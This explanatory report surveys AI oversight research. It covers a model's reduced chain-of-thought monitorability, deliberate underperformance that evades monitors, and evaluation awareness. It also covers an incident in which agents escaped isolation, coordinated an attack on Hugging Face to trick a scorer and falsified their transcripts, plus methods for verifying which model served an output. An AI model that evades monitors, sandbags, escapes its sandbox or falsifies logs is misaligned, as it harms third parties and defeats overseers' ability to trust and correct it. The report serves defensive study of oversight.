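OpenAI then tested whether Astra would use this control to avoid a monitor. Researchers instructed it to attack a decoy server. When they didn't mention monitoring in the prompt, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they mentioned such a monitor, without asking the model to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every attack.

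A model's actions reveal less when it deliberately does badly on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor looking specifically for underperformance caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. On a coding benchmark, it caught none of Astra's.

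Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens while it worked on a coding task. A monitor with access to everything always detected the mathematics. This result agrees with METR's clue experiment. However, Astra can do more without writing anything down than Sol could, so the finding covers fewer tasks than it would have for earlier models.

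OpenAI points out that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, misbehaviour that the monitor missed could account for some of the apparent improvement.

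*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, quotes an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki: "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in this ability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit.

### Recurrent depth and computation without text

On the day of Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer. Such a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. According to Fortune, safety experts feared that because of this, some of Astra's reasoning no longer appears in its chain of thought.

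OpenAI's statements confirm that Astra is harder to monitor but don't support the claim that its architecture is the main reason. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a reply in which Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" and said that Astra can do not much more sequential computation without writing than GPT-4 could. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the change in how well Astra controls its reasoning, but this doesn't directly address Astra's greater ability to solve problems without text.

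Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also doubts parts of the press coverage. He argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Reuse adds computation before the model writes each token, as extra layers would, so the model might need fewer written steps. Making an ordinary model larger can have the same effect.

A more useful measure is how many steps in a row a model can compute before it has to write something. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to calculate this from a model's design, building on work at Google DeepMind. Capping the number of loops per token limits hidden reasoning only if intermediate results have to return through the text. Some designs might let the early layers at one token read the results of the final loop at previous tokens, so the model could continue a long calculation while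 writing filler. Outsiders would need details of the architecture to rule this out.

They can measure the effect on behaviour without those details. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. In results included in OpenAI's system card, AISI estimates that Astra can solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautions that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Even so, a model that can do this much without writing out its reasoning would hardly need a chain of thought to notice that a prompt looks like a test.

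A new architecture does not always make reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that DiffusionGemma, which generates text differently from the ordinary Gemma model, is about as monitorable even though its chains of thought are shorter. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies hint tests to looped models. Its score measures how often the monitor detects a hint's influence but does not count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

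### Raw reasoning and summaries

These results depend on access to the raw chain of thought. Guan and colleagues had to leave the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 families out of their comparison because those models' APIs provided only summaries. Outsiders without special access can't measure how monitorable such models' raw reasoning is.

Besides leaving things out, a summary can make unclear reasoning look clear. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. It expects more context would explain some of these phrases, but not all. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in later turns of a long task. A fluent summary would probably hide these difficulties.

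In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing from the API that AISI used. AISI intends to rely on summaries to monitor models during its cyber evaluations, and warns that such gaps could undermine that monitoring. An evaluator who finds no suspicious remarks would first have to check how much of the session the summaries cover.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to Astra's raw reasoning for two of the three days of testing. References to being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison and found such references in 27.7% of samples at the lower of these settings. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its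 alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period. Without the raw reasoning, Apollo might have given these results more weight.

### What METR found in GPT-5 models' reasoning

METR has had access to raw reasoning from several models in the GPT-5 series. It used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating on tasks.

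In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and recognised that it was in an alignment test in 14%. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. But within individual test scenarios, GPT-5 was not consistently more or less deceptive in samples where it showed this awareness.

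In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Of these, 31 came from AI research tasks, 20 from tests of strategies for subverting oversight, and 30 from scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, leaking or murder. METR read the last group by hand and checked the rest with a monitor based on GPT-5. The monitor flagged seven runs for deliberate underperformance, but manual review showed that all seven were false alarms.

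METR found no sign that the model had considered underperforming but describes its evidence as weak. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning, so it could have missed some real ones. Even if a perfect search found nothing in 81 independent runs, the model could still plausibly reason this way in nearly 4% of runs. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

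The traces contained what METR calls "non-standard language", which it had also seen in GPT-5. In one trace, the model was deciding whether to reuse known solutions to programming problems without checking them, and wrote that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". In context, the phrase seems to mean code that only appears to work, but METR does not settle on a meaning. Another trace, about an executive trapped in a life-threatening situation, had clipped grammar but was easier to follow. In it, the model considered letting the man come to harm and decided against it. METR saw some limited evidence that non-standard language was rarer in this model's traces than in GPT-5's.

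Guan and colleagues' tests offer a partial check on odd language of this kind. If an unfamiliar phrase hides something a monitor needs, the monitor should make more mistakes and the score should fall. A lower score can show that the reasoning has become less legible overall, but an evaluator can't use it to work out what a particular phrase means.

METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise METR's tasks, given how METR was running them. The model could then have underperformed on purpose, and METR had no good way to rule this out. METR had not yet analysed reasoning traces across all the runs behind its main capability estimate, but hoped to do so in future evaluations.

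By June 2026, METR (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR warned that further training might simply make models better at evading monitoring. It argued that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

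## What the records of the Hugging Face attack could show

Within weeks, METR got a limited form of this access, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a system OpenAI used to distribute software packages. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence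 that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company's offices. They had the agents' message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

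### From records to claims

The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. For each stretch of transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, looked up their context and wrote an analysis. The investigators checked parts of this work by hand, but it ran to well over a thousand pages, and they had little time to read the results of several searches.

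A search can find only what the transcripts contain, so the investigators also estimated how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Judging only from a sample this small, the true figures could be as low as about 95% and 86%.

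On an earlier visit, the same test had shown that OpenAI's data was seriously incomplete. At the time, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack in their sample, they could trace only three to an author in the dataset. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the dataset held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a larger set with a simple text search for the board's address. The test let the investigators measure how complete OpenAI's data was instead of relying on its assurance.

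The test covers only the main message board, but some agents exchanged files through outside services or left messages elsewhere in the package system. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through that system. The investigators had a similar impression but did not check the figure carefully. An agent that helped with the attack without using the main board could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

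Matching messages to transcripts also corrected misreadings. The messages were terse and full of private jargon, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a joint project. After tracing messages to the agents that wrote them, they learned that it was a name agents had given themselves. It usually referred to one agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. That training could explain why the agents followed one another's instructions so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this under the terms of the investigation.

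### Counts, sequences and motives

The message count is among the most reliable findings. Software sorted the board's 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, and decoded about three quarters of the files it identified. Anyone with the same data could repeat this. The figure of 1,200 agents is almost as direct, since a text search for the board's address returned 1,196 transcripts.

The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The definition included preparatory steps, such as searching the internet for leaked Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have joined only briefly. The figure is a reasonable guide to the attack's scale, but a stricter definition would lower it.

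To reconstruct the sequence of events, the investigators had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They found moments when an agent saw the current time, then estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of these. Where an agent rarely saw the time, the error could reach several hours.

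The records are accurate enough to establish the main sequence of events. The message board appeared late on 8 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face, a source outside OpenAI, reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. It is less certain which agent had an idea first. One agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the board existed, and the investigators suspect an error in the timing, the order of the transcript or the classification.

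The records also don't show why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. These included all eleven that the AI analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Because the runs ended when they did, nobody knows how these agents would finally have tried to cheat, or whether they would have succeeded.

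METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many press accounts instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have submitted the answers. The evidence that the scorer was the main motive is fairly strong, because it rests partly on what the agents had already achieved and not only on the reasons they gave.

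The evidence about individual agents' motives is weaker. An AI analyst labelled the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89, and a wish to help peers in 21. It judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. The labels are also based only on what the agents wrote, which can omit what determined a decision.

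Some of the most important findings are that certain behaviours were rare or absent. AI analysts searched for attempts to warn a human and found between three and six agents that considered it, but none that did. They also found little reasoning about deceiving people, though a few agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face. These findings are only as reliable as the analysts' ability to recognise the behaviours.

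### Analysts that took the agents' side

In The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the analysts' work "very credulous" and says the agents' reasoning often swayed them. One analyst's summary of a malicious code submission did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

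The analysts also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

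They also could not rule out that their main analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deliberately deceived them. It was one of the two models behind the attack and had cooperated extensively with other agents in it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Repeating the searches with a model from another developer would be a useful check. For now, the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves less confidence than the counts, because an analyst that believed the agents too readily would tend to miss such attempts.

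### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they evaluated. Parts of these transcripts recorded a command the agent had not run or an output the command had not produced. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases that they found by other means.

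The agents had gained control of part of the software that runs their commands, so false information entered the tool logs. Many agents also edited log files in their own working environments. Those edits did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. This is a strong argument for keeping an independent copy of any log a model can alter, somewhere the model can't reach.

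An independent copy protects a record from later editing, but the copy will still contain false entries if the agent can interfere with an action before the system records it. To detect false entries, an investigator needs a second record from somewhere the agent doesn't control. For an attack on another company, this could be the victim's server logs.

The raw reasoning also helped to expose the falsifications. Some agents remarked in it that a test of falsified output had worked. A dedicated search found no evidence that agents had manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and the investigators aren't sure why they didn't. A model with Astra's control over its reasoning might not leave such clues.

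Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that an agent falsified its transcript on a larger scale without leaving a trace. They consider it unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some attempts in between the small tests and a perfect deception. The message board is harder to verify. Agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days. They also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts it gave them.

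### Scope, time and terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the origin of the behaviour in training, any broader pattern of similar incidents, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

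The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying the outside investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important one. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably reveals more about how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, criticised the industry's secrecy more generally. She argued that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite their makers' concerns about intellectual property, so AI companies could allow it too.

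OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the raw reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, how large the agents' budgets were and how often their working environments reset. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore see where the main gaps are, but they can't compare the paraphrases with the original text.

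Wijk and colleagues respond to some of these concerns in their report. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They also praise OpenAI for answering their questions openly and for inviting them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

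Those extra visits changed the findings considerably:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The kinds of messages agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
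| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote which messages, how the joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI deserves credit for the extensions, but the table also supports the critics' complaint about time. If the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned, the investigators would have missed the falsified transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had not detected.

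OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering the full two months. The outside investigators had not seen it in advance, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR set out its requirements for a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. Outside researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need either complete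 transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, as well as interviews with staff.

METR also asks to search the training data with AI classifiers, which could show how often similar incidents occurred during training. A more thorough investigation would include *ablations*, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. METR expects this work to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial investigations to establish the basic facts.

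At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and a nearly complete set of transcripts for one week. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The company told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would still try to cheat if they gave it a solvable task or removed the message board.

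## Technical proof of which model produced an output

The transcripts from the July attack record what the agents wrote but can't prove which model wrote it. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through an API has the same problem, because the model's name in the reply is only a label that the provider's software attaches.

Providers can cheat to save money, either by *quantising* a model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by sending some requests to a smaller one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies "shadow APIs", unofficial services that make false claims about the models they sell. Other discrepancies are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely next token, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. In both cases, the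 model the public uses may behave differently from the one the evaluator tested.

### Comparing samples of text

With black-box access, an auditor can compare the API's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to both, with the same settings. They measure the similarity k of two replies to a prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Then they calculate

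distance = average k(two reference replies) + average k(two API replies) − 2 × average k(one of each)

If both sources run the same model, the distance between their sets of replies should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor can pool the replies, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ, accepting a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

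Gao and colleagues simulated this with models of up to 70 billion parameters. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. They then audited 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11, when chance alone would explain only one or two. Some services differed more from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have. The test can't show whether such a provider was saving money or had made a mistake.

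A provider can evade the test by substituting only some of the replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from a large model with replies from its 8-bit quantised version. When 20% came from the quantised version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, it rarely detected quantisation even when every reply came from the quantised version. A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and answer only those with the real model. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

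*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to work even when providers try to detect audits. The auditor requests one reply per prompt and ranks it among about 100 replies from a local copy of the claimed model, by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the provider is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely.

Other tests look for changes over time, so an evaluator could use them to check whether a service still runs the model it ran during the assessment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects even a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, but only 23% of the services it could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text.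 It looks for prompts on which the model is evenly split between two next tokens, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which one the model picks. This method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones, but it can't show which model the service was running at the start.

All these tests depend on a reference that the auditor trusts. Outsiders have no copy of the weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so the shadow API study used the official API as its reference. It found that the GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini sold by one unofficial service gave outputs that were statistically different from the official API's. Passing such a test does not certify faithful serving, according to the study. An evaluator who doubts the developer also can't rely on the official API, since the developer supplies it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026)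 tests for substitution using only the reasoning summaries that users see.

### Rerunning an output

A verifier who has the weights can repeat the calculation, but the result may not match exactly. Rounding varies slightly between runs, as in Geiping's test of nearly tied experts, and a small difference can change a token and everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, run 1,000 times on one prompt, produced 80 different outputs even though it always chose its most likely token.

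Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. A common way to choose the next token is to add T × g to each score, where T is the temperature and g is a random number drawn separately for each token, and take the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which anyone who knows it can generate the same sequence.

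The provider and the verifier agree on the seed. The verifier then runs the prompt and the provider's reply through a trusted copy of the model, works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position, and calculates

gap = (ℓ[verifier's token] + T × g[verifier's token]) − (ℓ[provider's token] + T × g[provider's token])

The gap is zero when the tokens match, and an honest provider's tokens match more than 98% of the time. Rounding noise causes a few small gaps, while a wrong model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with averages from outputs known to be correct.

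With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated 4-bit versions of the models from the originals. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The largest model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. When honest providers of that model used different types of chip, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

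The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the verifier can process a finished reply several times faster than the provider wrote it. But the verifier needs the complete text. A reasoning model's answer depends on the chain of thought before it, so an evaluator who has only a summary can't check the answer this way. Anyone without the weights also has to trust whoever does the check.

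Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends compressed activations along with the text. This version detects 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens. However, it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could produce the text in some other way, then run the correct model over it and send valid activations.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

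A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware calculates a *hash* of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the software changes at all. The hardware signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an *attestation*. A remote evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program they have inspected. If that program also hashes the model weights it loads, the attestation can cover the model too.

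Large models need many GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup where the main processor and the GPUs each supply an attestation, and the system encrypts the links between them. The GPUs release the session keys only after the attestations pass.

This slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one GPU and got 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15.4% fewer with a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building commercial services on this kind of hardware.

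The evaluator has to trust the chip manufacturers, whose protections have failed before. *πCreds* (2026) cites a practical attack in which researchers extracted signing keys by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. Manufacturers don't promise to resist physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a safety evaluation because the company under evaluation may own the machines.

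An attestation also identifies a program without showing what it does. If no outsider has inspected the code, a matching hash shows only that the same unknown program ran each time.

### Proofs that hide the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone check a calculation without seeing its secret inputs or trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider runs the model, expresses every step of the calculation as an equation, and produces a proof that all the equations hold for the committed weights.

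The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation because random tests can expose errors cheaply. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the tables of numbers A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

To check a claim that multiplying matrices A and B gives C, a checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong and the numbers in r come from a large enough set, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate random tests to the whole calculation, and mask the values so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. The random numbers come from a hash of the proof so far, so the provider can't choose convenient ones.

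Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 986 seconds to prepare and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes one that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents the other and compares the two.

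| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second (Qwen2.5, 4,096 tokens) |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
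| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's is measured against a widely used program for running models and Sable's against Solberg's own program. But proving has become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's rate, proving them would take about nine seconds.

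Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and an evaluator would have to test that version.

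Evaluators also need to know how much of a reply the proof covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. An optional setting checks the whole reply by a looser standard, but neither setting covers random sampling or detects whether the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers both, but each proof reveals a little about the calculation. About 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable mainly for open-weight models.

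The provider has to spend 39 minutes preparing each model for FlashProve, and repeat this after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design without that limit. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the fast program that people would normally use to check FlashProve's proofs. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

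Some claims go further than the public evidence. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes its framework as able to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The start-up Attestable has advertised speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but as of 12 August it had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat its tests, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

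A provider can save computing time by proving only part of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only a sample of them along with the weights that produced them. A full zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-parameter model used as a comparison took 388 seconds. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee because an error outside the sample goes unnoticed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers instead and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

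### Counting hidden reasoning tokens

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows one request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. A provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with filler. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that a false count doesn't change the output, so comparing samples of text can't reveal it.

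*Predictive Auditing* proposes PALACE, a method that estimates how many reasoning tokens a request should have needed. *CoIn* lets customers check the reported token count without seeing the reasoning text. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested PALACE and two other audits and found ways for a dishonest provider to evade all of them. For example, the provider can rewrite its answers so that PALACE predicts longer reasoning. The audits rely on evidence that usually accompanies a calculation, and a provider can fake that evidence without doing the calculation.

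*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes using a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware to tie each charge to a particular run of a particular model. Even an accurate token count wouldn't show that the reasoning was useful. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider can inflate the number of tokens even if it releases the full text.

The reasoning summaries in AISI's tests of Astra had gaps. A reliable count for each step would show an evaluator how much text is missing from such summaries, but not what it contained.

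### A protocol for a developer and an evaluator

Suppose a developer won't release its weights and an evaluator won't release the test questions, in case the developer trains on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use trusted hardware to keep both secret. If the two sides also publish hashes in advance, the protocol works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. The evaluator publishes a hash of the test questions and scoring code, with some random data added so that the developer can't confirm a guess about the questions. Neither side can now change its files without the other noticing.
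2. A trusted execution environment starts a program that both sides have inspected. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs an attestation that covers the program and the public key.
3. Both sides check the attestation, encrypt their files with keys that only this environment can recover, and send them.
4. The program decrypts the files, compares their hashes with the published ones and runs the test. It isolates the scoring code and the model so that they can't interfere with the program.
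5. The program outputs a single score. The hardware signs a statement linking that score to the hashes, both sides receive it, and a public log keeps a copy.

The test hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but both have to trust the hardware manufacturer. They could repeat the test on another manufacturer's hardware to guard against a false score, but then a flaw in either system could leak the questions or the weights.

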